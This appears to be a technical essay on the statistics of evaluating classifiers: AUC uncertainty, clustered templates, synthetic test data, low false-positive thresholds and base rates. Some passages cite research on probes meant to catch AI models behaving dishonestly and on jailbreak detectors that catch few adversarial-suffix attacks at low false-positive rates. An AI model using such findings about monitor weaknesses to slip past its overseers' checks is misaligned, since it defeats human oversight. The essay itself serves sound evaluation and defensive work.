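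Most of these methods fail when the observed AUC is exactly 1. The formulas of Hanley and McNeil and of DeLong and colleagues both give a standard error of zero, the logit is infinite, and every bootstrap sample also has an AUC of 1. A cruder argument still gives a lower bound. Suppose a test set has 20 positives and 20 negatives, and every positive scores higher than every negative. Matching each positive with a different negative gives 20 independent pairs. If the true AUC is A, the chance that the positive scores higher in all 20 pairs is A²⁰, which is 5 per cent when A is 0.86. A perfect score on this test is therefore good evidence that the true AUC is above 0.86, but this argument cannot show that it is above 0.95.

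### Many examples from few templates

All these formulas assume the examples are independent. Suppose an evaluator gives a language model 20 templates for misuse requests, such as "ask for help getting into a relative's bank account", and has it write 50 versions of each. A classifier that misses one version will probably miss many of the others, so the 1,000 requests contain much less information than 1,000 unrelated ones.

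Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of examples per template and ρ is the correlation between the results for two examples from the same template. For an AUC, an example's result is its share of correctly ordered pairs, as in DeLong's method. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3, or 15.7. The 1,000 requests are worth about 64 independent ones, and the true standard error is about four times the printed one.

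| Templates | Examples per template | Total examples | Equivalent independent examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 66 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 |

Writing more versions of the same 20 templates achieves almost nothing, since the equivalent number can never exceed 20/0.3, or 67.

ρ varies widely between test sets. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated it at 0.74 for school maths problems that share a template, but only about 0.04 for programming tasks that share a code repository. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice with about 45 questions per rule, ρ averaged 0.90. Its thousands of questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones, and accounting for this raised the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

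Qiu also measured the effect by drawing many sets of 100 maths problems and scoring a language model on each set. The standard deviation of the model's accuracy was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The ordinary 95 per cent interval was equally wide in both cases, so the share of intervals that contained the true accuracy fell from 99 per cent with 100 templates to 51 per cent with 10.

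Safety tests are vulnerable to the same mistake. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 458 prompts without a harmful answer shift the odds tenfold in favour of a harm rate of 0.5 per cent over one of 1 per cent. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, is large enough if its prompts are approximately independent, but a design effect of only 1.2 would reduce it to the equivalent of 433 independent prompts.

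To get an honest interval for an AUC, the evaluator can resample whole templates:

1. List the templates, and draw the same number from the list at random, with replacement.
2. Put every example from each drawn template into the new test set, twice if the template came up twice.
3. Calculate the AUC.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and take the middle 95 per cent of the results.

If positives and negatives come from separate templates, sampling the two groups of templates separately guarantees that both classes appear. If a template produced both classes, its examples should stay together.

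Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, tested this procedure on simulated blood tests from 100 pigs with six samples each, with each pig corresponding to a template. When all of a pig's samples belonged to one class and were strongly correlated, the ordinary bootstrap's 95 per cent intervals contained the true AUC in only 55 to 75 per cent of simulations. Resampling whole pigs raised this to about 94 per cent. The ordinary bootstrap did somewhat better, at 63 to 82 per cent, when some pigs contributed samples to both classes. This makes sense because a pig with high readings then raises the scores of both positives and negatives.

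Resampling needs a reasonable number of templates, though. In Qiu's experiment, the resampling intervals covered the true accuracy 85 per cent of the time with 10 templates. For programming tasks, coverage was 53 per cent with two repositories and zero with one, because every resample is then the same. A formula for clustered standard errors in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also relies on the clusters in the test set, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that such normal-theory corrections fail in small evaluations.

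Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For accuracy, this restored coverage to at least 93 per cent when the problems came from few sources. It worked less well for a harder measure that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, so evaluators should test the method before relying on it for AUC.

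### Choosing the best of many classifiers

Sampling error also inflates the measured performance of whichever classifier wins a comparison. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good classifiers, and each measured AUC has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so the winner's measured AUC is about 0.09 too high. If all 20 have a true AUC of 0.85, the team will report about 0.94.

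Teams usually test every classifier on the same examples, which reduces the problem. An unusually easy test set raises all the AUCs together, and this shared error doesn't affect which classifier wins. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to account for the resulting correlation when comparing two AUCs. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the winner's average advantage is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to about 0.05.

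A locked test set removes the bias. The team chooses its classifier, features and settings on other data, then tests once on the locked set and reports the result. If the team then changes the classifier and retests it on the same set, the set is no longer locked.

A team with too few examples to set some aside for a final test can use nested cross-validation. As in ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the team holds out each fifth of the examples in turn. Each time, it runs the whole selection process on the other four fifths, using a second cross-validation within them, and tests only the selected classifier on the held-out fifth. The selected classifier may differ each time, so the average AUC measures the performance of the selection process rather than of one finished classifier.

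Either method fails if versions of the same template are on both sides of the split. Qiu made this mistake at first by dividing the maths templates separately within each of their three difficulty levels. Most of the original questions behind one half therefore also appeared in the other half at a different level. The leak barely changed Qiu's accuracy results, but a classifier could gain from having trained on the same question.

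### False precision from generated samples

A generator can produce as many independent examples as the evaluator wants, which makes the standard error look very small. Suppose a hospital fits a generator to 50 real patients, 25 with a disease and 25 without, and draws 100,000 simulated patients. For an AUC of 0.90, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.001. Testing the classifier on the 50 real patients would give 0.046.

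A large simulated test set gives a small standard error, but only for the generator's own population, which is itself an estimate of the real one. In the two-normal model with both standard deviations at 1, an AUC of 0.90 requires a gap of 1.81 between the means. A gap estimated from 25 patients in each group has a standard error of 0.28. If the generator's gap is one standard error too low, at 1.53, the simulated AUC will converge to 0.86 however many patients the hospital generates.

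Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, found that analysts who treat synthetic records as real get far too many false positives, even when their estimates are unbiased. An existing correction factor did not solve this for deep generative models. The basic reason for the false positives, according to *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (2024), is that standard intervals ignore the size of the original dataset.

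*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) illustrates the effect with survey answers written by language models. In its example, the interval was too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated answers, while with 18 or more it was narrow but missed the true value. The paper proposes limiting the number of simulated answers so that the interval stays wide enough to cover the true value.

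The hospital could instead resample its 50 patients, refit the generator each time and measure how much the AUC changes. This would reveal more than training several generators on the same patients, although it would not detect a bias built into the generator's design. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) reports that most existing methods ignore the uncertainty that generation adds, and calls a general solution an open problem.

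Language models are trained on far more than 50 cases, so a model that writes misuse requests from a handful of real ones may add variety, or it may produce requests that are much alike.

### Training with a handful of positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied how few positive examples a probe needs in training. They had in mind an AI company that has caught its model misbehaving only a few times but has plenty of examples of normal behaviour. They trained probes to detect spam emails on Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers from the MASK benchmark on Llama-3.3-70B. They trained some probes on equal numbers of positives and negatives, and others on the same few positives with a large set of negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK). Half the examples in the separate test sets were positive.

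With ten positives or fewer, the extra negatives generally helped:

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUC | Change in TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

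The probes were trained on emails, and their benefit did not clearly carry over to text messages. The researchers also removed emails that the language model itself misclassified, which probably made the spam task easier than it would be in deployment.

They then had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam from one to ten real emails. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUC by 0.026 and the TPR by 0.104, roughly as much as doubling the number of real emails. Ten or twenty times as many positives made performance worse, especially when GPT-4o-mini had very few real emails to work from. The researchers suspect that the probes began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. Their program rejected exact duplicates, but they still found some highly similar emails when they read the generated ones.

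These gains are averages over the five probes with the highest AUCs, so selection may have affected them. Doubling the positives worked best for those five, but tripling them worked best on average across all 13 types of probe.

The number of positives needed to train a probe is separate from the number needed to test it. A company might train a useful probe on three verified incidents. If it then tested the probe on three more incidents and 1,750 normal conversations, an AUC of 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.12. Tyagi and Heimersheim could measure changes of a few hundredths because spam and dishonest answers to test prompts are easy to collect.

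## Thresholds, low false positive rates and rare misuse

AUC summarizes a classifier's performance across all thresholds, but an operator uses only one. A company that reviews flagged conversations by hand can handle only a few false alarms, so it sets a high threshold to keep the false positive rate very low. A classifier with a high AUC may catch few positives at that threshold.

### TPR at a fixed FPR

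Take the two normal distributions from earlier, with means 2 apart and standard deviations of 1, which give an AUC of 0.92. An FPR of 1 per cent requires a threshold 2.33 above the negatives' mean. This is also 0.33 above the positives' mean, so the classifier catches only 37 per cent of positives. For an FPR of 0.1 per cent, the threshold rises to 3.09 and the TPR falls to 14 per cent. In general,

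TPR = Φ(d − z)

where d is the gap between the means and z is the distance from the negatives' mean to the threshold.

| AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 0.92 | 37% | 14% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 74% |

The table assumes that both classes vary equally. Suppose the negatives stay the same and the positives' standard deviation changes, with their mean moved so that the AUC is still 0.92:

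| Standard deviation of positives | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 66% | 51% |

A simulation can therefore give the right AUC and a badly wrong TPR. The top row is the most likely result when the positives are very similar, such as many versions of one template.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Beyond AUROC*. They tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal signals against twelve families of attack. One family, SAA, puts a harmful request into a fixed template and adds a string of text designed to defeat the model's safety training. On Llama-2, a detector called MTK had an AUC of 0.94 against SAA but caught only 11 per cent of the attacks at an FPR of about 5 per cent. If the scores for attacks and non-attacks were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with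 that AUC would catch over 70 per cent at the same FPR. A slightly lower threshold, with an FPR of 7.6 per cent, caught every attack, so the attacks missed at the first threshold must have scored just below it.

The original SAA prompts all made the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a new set with 850 different requests in the same template. MTK again caught 11 per cent. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, no internal detector caught more than 42 per cent of attacks on average across the families, although mean AUCs were as high as 0.96. McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes had a similar true positive rate, 43 per cent, at the same false positive rate.

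A classifier can also be useful despite a low AUC. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023) compares two hypothetical detectors. One identifies 1 per cent of generated texts perfectly and guesses on the rest, while the other is right 50.5 per cent of the time on every text. They have the same AUC, but only the first can identify any text reliably. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) recommends reporting the TPR of membership inference attacks at an FPR of 0.1 per cent or less, and finds that most earlier attacks performed poorly by this measure.

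### Partial AUC

The TPR at a single FPR can change sharply if the threshold moves a little, as it did for SAA. The partial AUC instead measures the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of zero up to a chosen maximum f. Its largest possible value is f, and dividing it by f gives the average TPR over that range. For the equal-spread normals with an AUC of 0.92, the average TPR up to an FPR of 1 per cent is 26 per cent.

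Partial AUC can reverse a comparison between classifiers. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, tested malware detectors on 200,000 files, half of them malicious. Dividing their partial areas by the largest possible value gives these averages:

| Detector | AUC | Average TPR up to 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
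| LightGBM (16 sets of decision trees) | 0.9862 | 61% |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.9815 | 0% |
| Bayesian MalConv (neural network) | 0.9747 | 41% |

Logistic regression has a higher AUC than MalConv but is useless at the false positive rates (FPRs) that antivirus software needs. Nguyen and colleagues say that companies want an FPR of at most 0.1 per cent, and preferably 0.001 per cent. Experts consulted for *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (Škvára, 2023) put the limit at around 0.01 per cent.

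*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends partial AUCs, calculated only up to a practical FPR. Evaluators should choose this maximum FPR before they see the results, because when two ROC curves cross, the choice can change which classifier scores higher.

### When almost everything is negative

Even a low FPR can produce mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If π is the prevalence, Bayes' rule gives

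precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is misuse and the classifier catches 90 per cent of it. A million conversations then contain 100 cases of misuse, and the classifier flags 90 of them:

| FPR | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

On a test set that is half misuse, the classifier in the first row would have a precision of 99 per cent. Evaluators who report precision on a balanced simulated set should therefore recalculate it for the prevalence they expect in deployment.

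The AUC barely differs between the first two rows. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, a classifier with a TPR of 90 per cent at an FPR of 1 per cent has an AUC of 0.995, and one with the same TPR at an FPR of 0.05 per cent has an AUC of 0.9994.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about computer security. In its example, a small network produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 is part of an intrusion. Even a detector that catches every one of these records needs an FPR of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. Lowering the TPR from 100 to 70 per cent reduces precision only to 58 per cent, but keeping the TPR at 100 per cent and raising the FPR to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to 2 per cent. Axelsson concludes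 that false alarms, not missed intrusions, limit what a detector can do.

He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Based on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, he thought most people would stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were false.

Axelsson also compared published detectors with his requirement and found that several had FPRs between ten and a thousand times too high. The best system in one of the DARPA evaluations came close to meeting it, but only against simulated background traffic. When the evaluators introduced new attacks, detection rates fell sharply while false alarms did not increase. Axelsson suspected that false alarms did not increase because the background traffic had stayed the same. Varying only the positives in a simulation does not test how a classifier reacts to unfamiliar negatives.

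He assumed the prevalence, and he calls that assumption subjective. His conclusion is weaker where positives are more common. Nguyen and colleagues cite a ratio of 80 harmless files to each malicious one on a network. At that ratio, a classifier with a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 1 per cent has a precision of 53 per cent.

Low precision also matters less if checking a flag takes little effort. An AI company could pass flagged conversations to a slower, more accurate classifier before anyone reads them. If the second classifier cleared 95 per cent of the false flags and kept all the correct ones, the combined FPR would fall from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. But the conversations that the first classifier wrongly flagged are hard negatives, so the company should test the second classifier on those rather than on ordinary traffic.

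### Thresholds that do not transfer

An operator who chooses a threshold on simulated data also needs the scores, not just their order, to be the same in deployment. Suppose both classes score half a standard deviation higher in deployment than in the simulation. Positives still rank above negatives as often as before, so the AUC is still 0.92. But a threshold chosen for an FPR of 1 per cent now gives an FPR of 3.4 per cent. A million harmless conversations produce about 34,000 false flags instead of 10,000, while the TPR rises from 37 to 57 per cent.

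If both classes score half a standard deviation lower instead, the FPR falls to 0.2 per cent and the TPR to 20 per cent. This may be harder to notice, because reviewers see fewer false alarms and have no record of the misuse the classifier missed. The relative error is larger for stricter thresholds. With the upward shift, a threshold chosen for an FPR of 0.01 per cent would produce an FPR more than six times as high.

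Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, chose thresholds for Google's mammography system using data from 2016. In 2023 they ran it at two London breast screening services without letting it affect patients' care. The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 on both the old and the new data. But the system recalled 11.3 per cent of women at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. These recall rates are close to FPRs, since fewer than 1 per cent of the women had a cancer found at screening.

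Kelly and colleagues then raised the thresholds using the new data, and the recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent. The new data contained only 73 cancers, so a fall of 0.01 or 0.02 in the AUC could have gone unnoticed. The recall rates are more certain because they come from thousands of women. Newer equipment may have contributed to the change. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9 per cent of women scanned on one manufacturer's newer machine and 6.3 per cent of those scanned on its predecessor.

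The jailbreak detectors had a similar problem with curated prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues chose thresholds for an FPR of 5 per cent on 200 prompts from Dolly, a set of instructions written to train language models. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, MTK's FPR was between 12 and 27 per cent, depending on the language model. With only 200 prompts, chance could explain an FPR of up to about 9 per cent. A threshold based on an equally small sample of real users' prompts gave a lower FPR, so the kind of prompt mattered as well as the number.

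With the original thresholds, MTK's average TPR on Llama-2 was 97 per cent, but the FPR on real users' prompts was 24 per cent. When the researchers chose new thresholds on real users' prompts, the FPR returned to about 5 per cent, but the average TPR fell to 57 per cent. Only the negatives had changed, so the AUC would probably have changed too, unlike in the half-deviation example.

A threshold can miss its target FPR even when the data have not shifted. Researchers often draw the ROC curve for a test set and read off the TPR at a chosen FPR, such as 0.1 per cent. This assumes that an operator would know which threshold gives that FPR on new data. Nguyen and colleagues say that every earlier malware study they knew of either did this or did not explain its method. When they chose thresholds on separate validation files instead, the TPR at a given FPR showed a relative difference of more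 than 30 per cent in some cases. One detector had an FPR of 0.15 per cent when the limit was 0.1 per cent, even though they had aimed slightly below the limit.

### AUCs close to 1

In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) measured how well a threshold transfers between synthetic and real data. They trained an image generator on chest scans of people with and without Covid-19. They then took a classifier trained on real scans and tested it on 16,761 real images and 16,761 synthetic ones. The AUC was 0.9996 on the real images and 0.9985 on the synthetic ones.

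The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, differed more. At the default threshold of 0.5, it was 0.025 lower on the synthetic images when the researchers compared a range of thresholds, and 0.018 lower in a separate comparison that averaged five versions of the classifier. The best threshold differed too:

| Where the threshold came from | Threshold | F1 gap between real and synthetic images |
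|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Tuned on real validation images | 0.24 | 0.013 |
| Tuned on synthetic test images | 0.09 | 0.008 |

The last row has the smallest gap, but Ibrahim and colleagues advise against tuning on synthetic images because it hides how much performance is lost when they replace real ones. A hospital that used a threshold of 0.09 instead of 0.24 would also flag every real image scoring between the two.

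When AUCs are close to 1, a difference of only 0.001 can reflect a substantial loss of separation between the classes. Here, the share of positive-negative pairs ranked in the wrong order nearly quadrupled, from 0.04 to 0.15 per cent. If the scores in each class were normal with equal spread, the gap between the class means would have shrunk by about half a standard deviation, enough to lower an AUC of 0.76 to 0.63. Agreement between two AUCs above 0.99 is therefore weak evidence that a simulation matches reality, and a harder task would be a better test.

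The study used one generator and one collection of scans. The generator had trained on about 70 per cent of the pool that the real test images came from, so its images may have matched those test images better than they would match scans from another hospital.

Ibrahim and colleagues also used synthetic images to compare the classifier's performance across patients of different ages and sexes, measured by the Matthews correlation between its decisions and the correct labels. Seven groups ranked in the same order on the synthetic images as on a large set of real images, while the ranking on a small real set had a rank correlation of only 0.61 with that on the large one. For groups with fewer than 1,500 images in the small real set, the synthetic estimates were closer to the large set's values, with an average error of 0.08 compared with 0.18 for the small set. For bigger groups, the small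 set was closer, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.18 for the synthetic images.

### How many negatives a low FPR requires

A classifier can produce no false positives in a test even if its true FPR is above zero. If the true FPR is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent negatives is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so an evaluator who sees no false positives can say with 95 per cent confidence that the FPR is below 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for series of more than 30 patients.

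To show that an FPR is below 0.1 per cent, an evaluator therefore needs 3,000 independent negatives with no false positives, or 30,000 for 0.01 per cent. One false positive raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which increases the requirement for 0.1 per cent to about 4,700 negatives.

Negatives written from a few templates provide much less information than the same number of independent ones. With the design effect of 15.7 from the earlier example, 3,000 templated negatives are equivalent to about 190 independent ones, which raises the upper bound on the false positive rate from 0.1 to 1.6 per cent.

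Estimating an FPR accurately takes far more data than bounding it. Nguyen and colleagues advise that the size of the test set multiplied by the FPR should be at least 100, so an FPR of 0.1 per cent requires at least 100,000 cases. With 100 expected false positives, the standard error of the count is about 10, or 10 per cent of the estimate.

When misuse is rare, live traffic is a better source of negatives than a simulation, even without labels. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is misuse and the classifier flags 0.30 per cent of all conversations. Correct flags can account for at most 0.01 percentage points of that, so the FPR is between 0.29 and 0.30 per cent. Similarly, for an FPR of about 0.1 per cent, the company can set its threshold at the score that only 0.1 per cent of live conversations exceed. Unlabelled traffic does not reveal the TPR, however, because nobody knows which unflagged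 conversations were misuse.

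## Testing whether a simulation resembles and predicts real data

An evaluator with some real data can use it to check a simulation before relying on the simulated AUC. Some checks compare the simulated data with the real data, and others compare how classifiers perform on each. Evaluators need both kinds of check, because a simulation that looks realistic can still give the wrong AUC, and one that looks artificial can still rank classifiers correctly.

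### Telling simulated examples from real ones

The classifier two-sample test trains a second classifier, a discriminator, to tell simulated examples from real ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of real and simulated examples, and label each one by its source.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train the discriminator on the rest.
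4. Measure its accuracy on the examples set aside.
5. Calculate how likely a guesser would be to do as well.

If the simulated and real data come from the same distribution, the discriminator can only guess. Its accuracy on n test examples then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 for 100 examples and 0.016 for 1,000. An accuracy of 0.55 is therefore unremarkable with 100 examples but strong evidence of a difference with 1,000. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives a discriminator with a true accuracy of 0.55 a 26 per cent chance of a significant result at the 5 per cent level with 100 test examples, and a 94 per cent chance with 1,000.

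An evaluator can report the discriminator's AUC instead of its accuracy. An AUC near 0.5 means this discriminator could not distinguish simulated data from real data, though a stronger one might. A flexible discriminator can detect subtler differences, but it needs more training data, which leaves fewer examples for testing it.

A high AUC may reflect a difference that is irrelevant to the task. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained image generators of various sizes on photographs of bedrooms and faces, some for a single pass through the data and others for 200. Discriminators that used raw pixels could tell real images from generated ones almost perfectly, however good the generated images looked, because all the generated images contained a checkerboard-like pattern. When the researchers instead used features from a network trained on natural photographs, the test results differed between generators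 that made good images and those that made bad ones.

A fraud evaluator can likewise give the discriminator only the features that the fraud classifier uses. Even then, the discriminator may detect a harmless difference. If simulated incomes contain a comma equally often in fraudulent and honest applications, the discriminator will detect the comma, but the comma won't help a classifier separate the two classes, and a blind baseline would correctly ignore it.

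Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest examining the examples the discriminator classifies most confidently, since real examples that it easily recognises as real may be of a kind the generator never produces. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) shows that the discriminator's odds, multiplied by a known constant, give the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common an input is in one set than in the other. Evaluators can also use this ratio to reweight simulated examples.

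The real examples should be excluded from the generator's training data. If a generator copies its training records, its output will match those records very closely but match new ones less well. Lopez-Paz and Oquab therefore recommend comparing the output with both training records and new ones, because the two results should be similar if the generator has not overfitted.

### Why to run the test within each class

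An evaluator should compare simulated positives with real positives, and simulated negatives with real negatives, because pooling the classes can mislead in both directions.

Suppose a simulation reproduces frauds and honest applications perfectly, but half of its applications are frauds, compared with 1 per cent in the bank's records. A discriminator that detects fraud will classify every fraud as simulated. By the formula for a single artefact, the discriminator's AUC is ½ + (0.5 − 0.01)/2, or about 0.75. The simulation fails the test because of a difference in prevalence, which has no effect on the fraud classifier's AUC.

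Suppose that the real and simulated sets are both 1 per cent fraud, the honest applications match perfectly, and the simulated frauds look nothing like real ones. The best possible discriminator has a pooled AUC of only 0.51, because it can't tell real from simulated in the 99 per cent of examples that are honest. Its AUC would be 1 on the frauds alone.

Separate tests also put a limit on the simulation's error. If the best possible discriminator has an AUC of D⁺ among positives and D⁻ among negatives, then

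|simulated AUC − real AUC| ≤ (2D⁺ − 1) + (2D⁻ − 1)

This follows from the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulated and real distributions assign to any group of positives. This distance is at most 2D⁺ − 1. Replacing the simulated positives with real ones changes the share of correctly ordered pairs by at most this distance, and the same argument applies to the negatives.

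If both discriminator AUCs are 0.55, the limit is 0.20, so a classifier with a simulated AUC of 0.95 could have a real AUC of 0.75. Most errors will be much smaller than this worst case. But a trained discriminator is rarely the best possible one, so a limit calculated from its AUC isn't guaranteed to hold.

Real positives are usually scarce. If the test contains 20 real positives and 1,000 simulated ones, a discriminator that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5 on average, with a standard error of 0.065. The AUC would therefore have to exceed about 0.61 to be good evidence of a difference between real and simulated positives. The evaluator also needs real positives outside the test set to train the discriminator. Negatives are easier, because a bank or AI company can compare simulated ones with live traffic, which is nearly all negative.

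### Training and testing on each kind of data

Researchers often judge synthetic data by training classifiers on it and seeing how well they work on real data. This is one cell in a table of four:

| Trained on | Tested on | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | Performance without any simulation |
| Synthetic | Real | Whether synthetic data are good for training |
| Real | Synthetic | Whether a synthetic test gives a classifier the right score |
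| Synthetic | Synthetic | Performance in a circular test |

Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, filled in the first two cells for three collections of network traffic. They wanted to train detectors without using original evidence, which investigators may have to leave untouched. They also trained detectors on a mixture of real and synthetic traffic. All the detectors used XGBoost, and the scores are F1 averaged over the malicious and benign classes:

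| Dataset | Real to real | Synthetic to real | Mixed to real |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Kitsune | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

On CICIDS2017, the synthetic data were almost as good for training as the real data. Vela and Pellicer attribute the lower score for mixed data to a change in the class ratio, since 78 per cent of the mixed training records were benign, compared with 60 per cent of the synthetic ones. This explanation is plausible, and repeating the experiment with a fixed ratio would test it. A change in the ratio can shift a classifier's scores without changing how it ranks the records, so AUC may have fallen less than F1, but the study doesn't report AUC.

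The good result did not hold on the other two datasets. On Kitsune, the detector trained on synthetic traffic flagged almost every connection. On UNSW-NB15, the published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 20 per cent of attacks and 16 per cent of benign connections, which is barely better than guessing.

Vela and Pellicer attribute the failures to the number of features, which was 78 in CICIDS2017, 45 in UNSW-NB15 and 7 in Kitsune, and suggest a minimum of about 30 numeric features. But UNSW-NB15 had more than 30 features and still failed, and three datasets are too few to locate a minimum. They are also inconsistent about the generator. They describe CTGAN in the methods section, but in the discussion they blame the limits of a Gaussian copula, a simpler statistical model, and recommend CTGAN as a remedy.

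None of these results comes from a test on synthetic data, so they don't show whether synthetic traffic is suitable for testing. A simulation can be as good as real data for training and still be misleading as a test. For example, in the two-normal model with standard deviations of 1, the real means might be 2 apart and the simulated means 4 apart. A classifier trained on the simulation correctly learns that higher values are more suspicious, and its AUC on real data (the synthetic-to-real cell) is 0.92, the same as if it had trained on real data. But its AUC on simulated data is 0.998, so anyone who used the simulation as a test would greatly overestimate the classifier.

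To check a synthetic test set, the evaluator should train a classifier on real data and compare its AUC on synthetic and real examples. Even if the two AUCs agree, the real test records may come from the same network as the generator's training data, and traffic from another network could give a different result, as Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) tests did for malicious prompts.

### Ranking classifiers in the right order

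Many evaluators only want to choose between classifiers. A simulation that overstates every AUC by 0.10 is good enough for this because it still ranks the classifiers correctly.

Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, compared model rankings on real and synthetic drone photographs. In one case, four vision systems had to find debris on roads. The researchers used 76 real images and 200 synthetic ones, which an image generator made by editing frames from real drone videos. They scored the systems by F1:

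| System | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 |

Every score was lower on synthetic images, but the four systems ranked in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Zhi and colleagues also bootstrapped an interval for the gap between each pair of systems. They counted a pair as preserved if both the real and the synthetic intervals excluded zero on the same side, and as unresolved if either included zero. The three pairs involving Gemini were preserved, and the other three were unresolved.

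The synthetic images are good evidence that Gemini is the best of the four systems, but weak evidence about which comes second. They also predict false alarms poorly, since Rex-Omni made 1.9 per image on real photographs and 10.2 on synthetic ones.

In the other case, the researchers tested four detectors of people and vehicles on 1,610 real images from VisDrone, a public collection, and on 446 synthetic images of scenes such as street vending and illegal parking. The scores are average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds, on a scale of 0 to 100:

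| Detector | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 |
| YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 |

The detector that came first on real images came last on synthetic ones, reversing the order of three of the six pairs of detectors. Zhi and colleagues give no intervals for these scores, and the real scores are all within about 2 points of each other, so the real order may be uncertain. A company that followed the synthetic ranking and chose RF-DETR would lose only 1.3 points on real images. But it would be badly wrong to expect RF-DETR's 13-point lead over Faster R-CNN on synthetic images to hold on real ones.

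The synthetic scenes also differed from VisDrone's, so this case doesn't show how well a simulation of VisDrone would have worked. Zhi and colleagues separately compared the synthetic images with 194 real images of the same kinds of scene. Pedestrians appeared in 81 per cent of the real illegal-parking images and in none of the synthetic ones. Small objects were rarer in the synthetic water-rescue images, where only 0.35 per cent of objects were below the real images' first-quartile size, compared with 25 per cent in the real images. The researchers don't claim that these differences caused the change in ranking.

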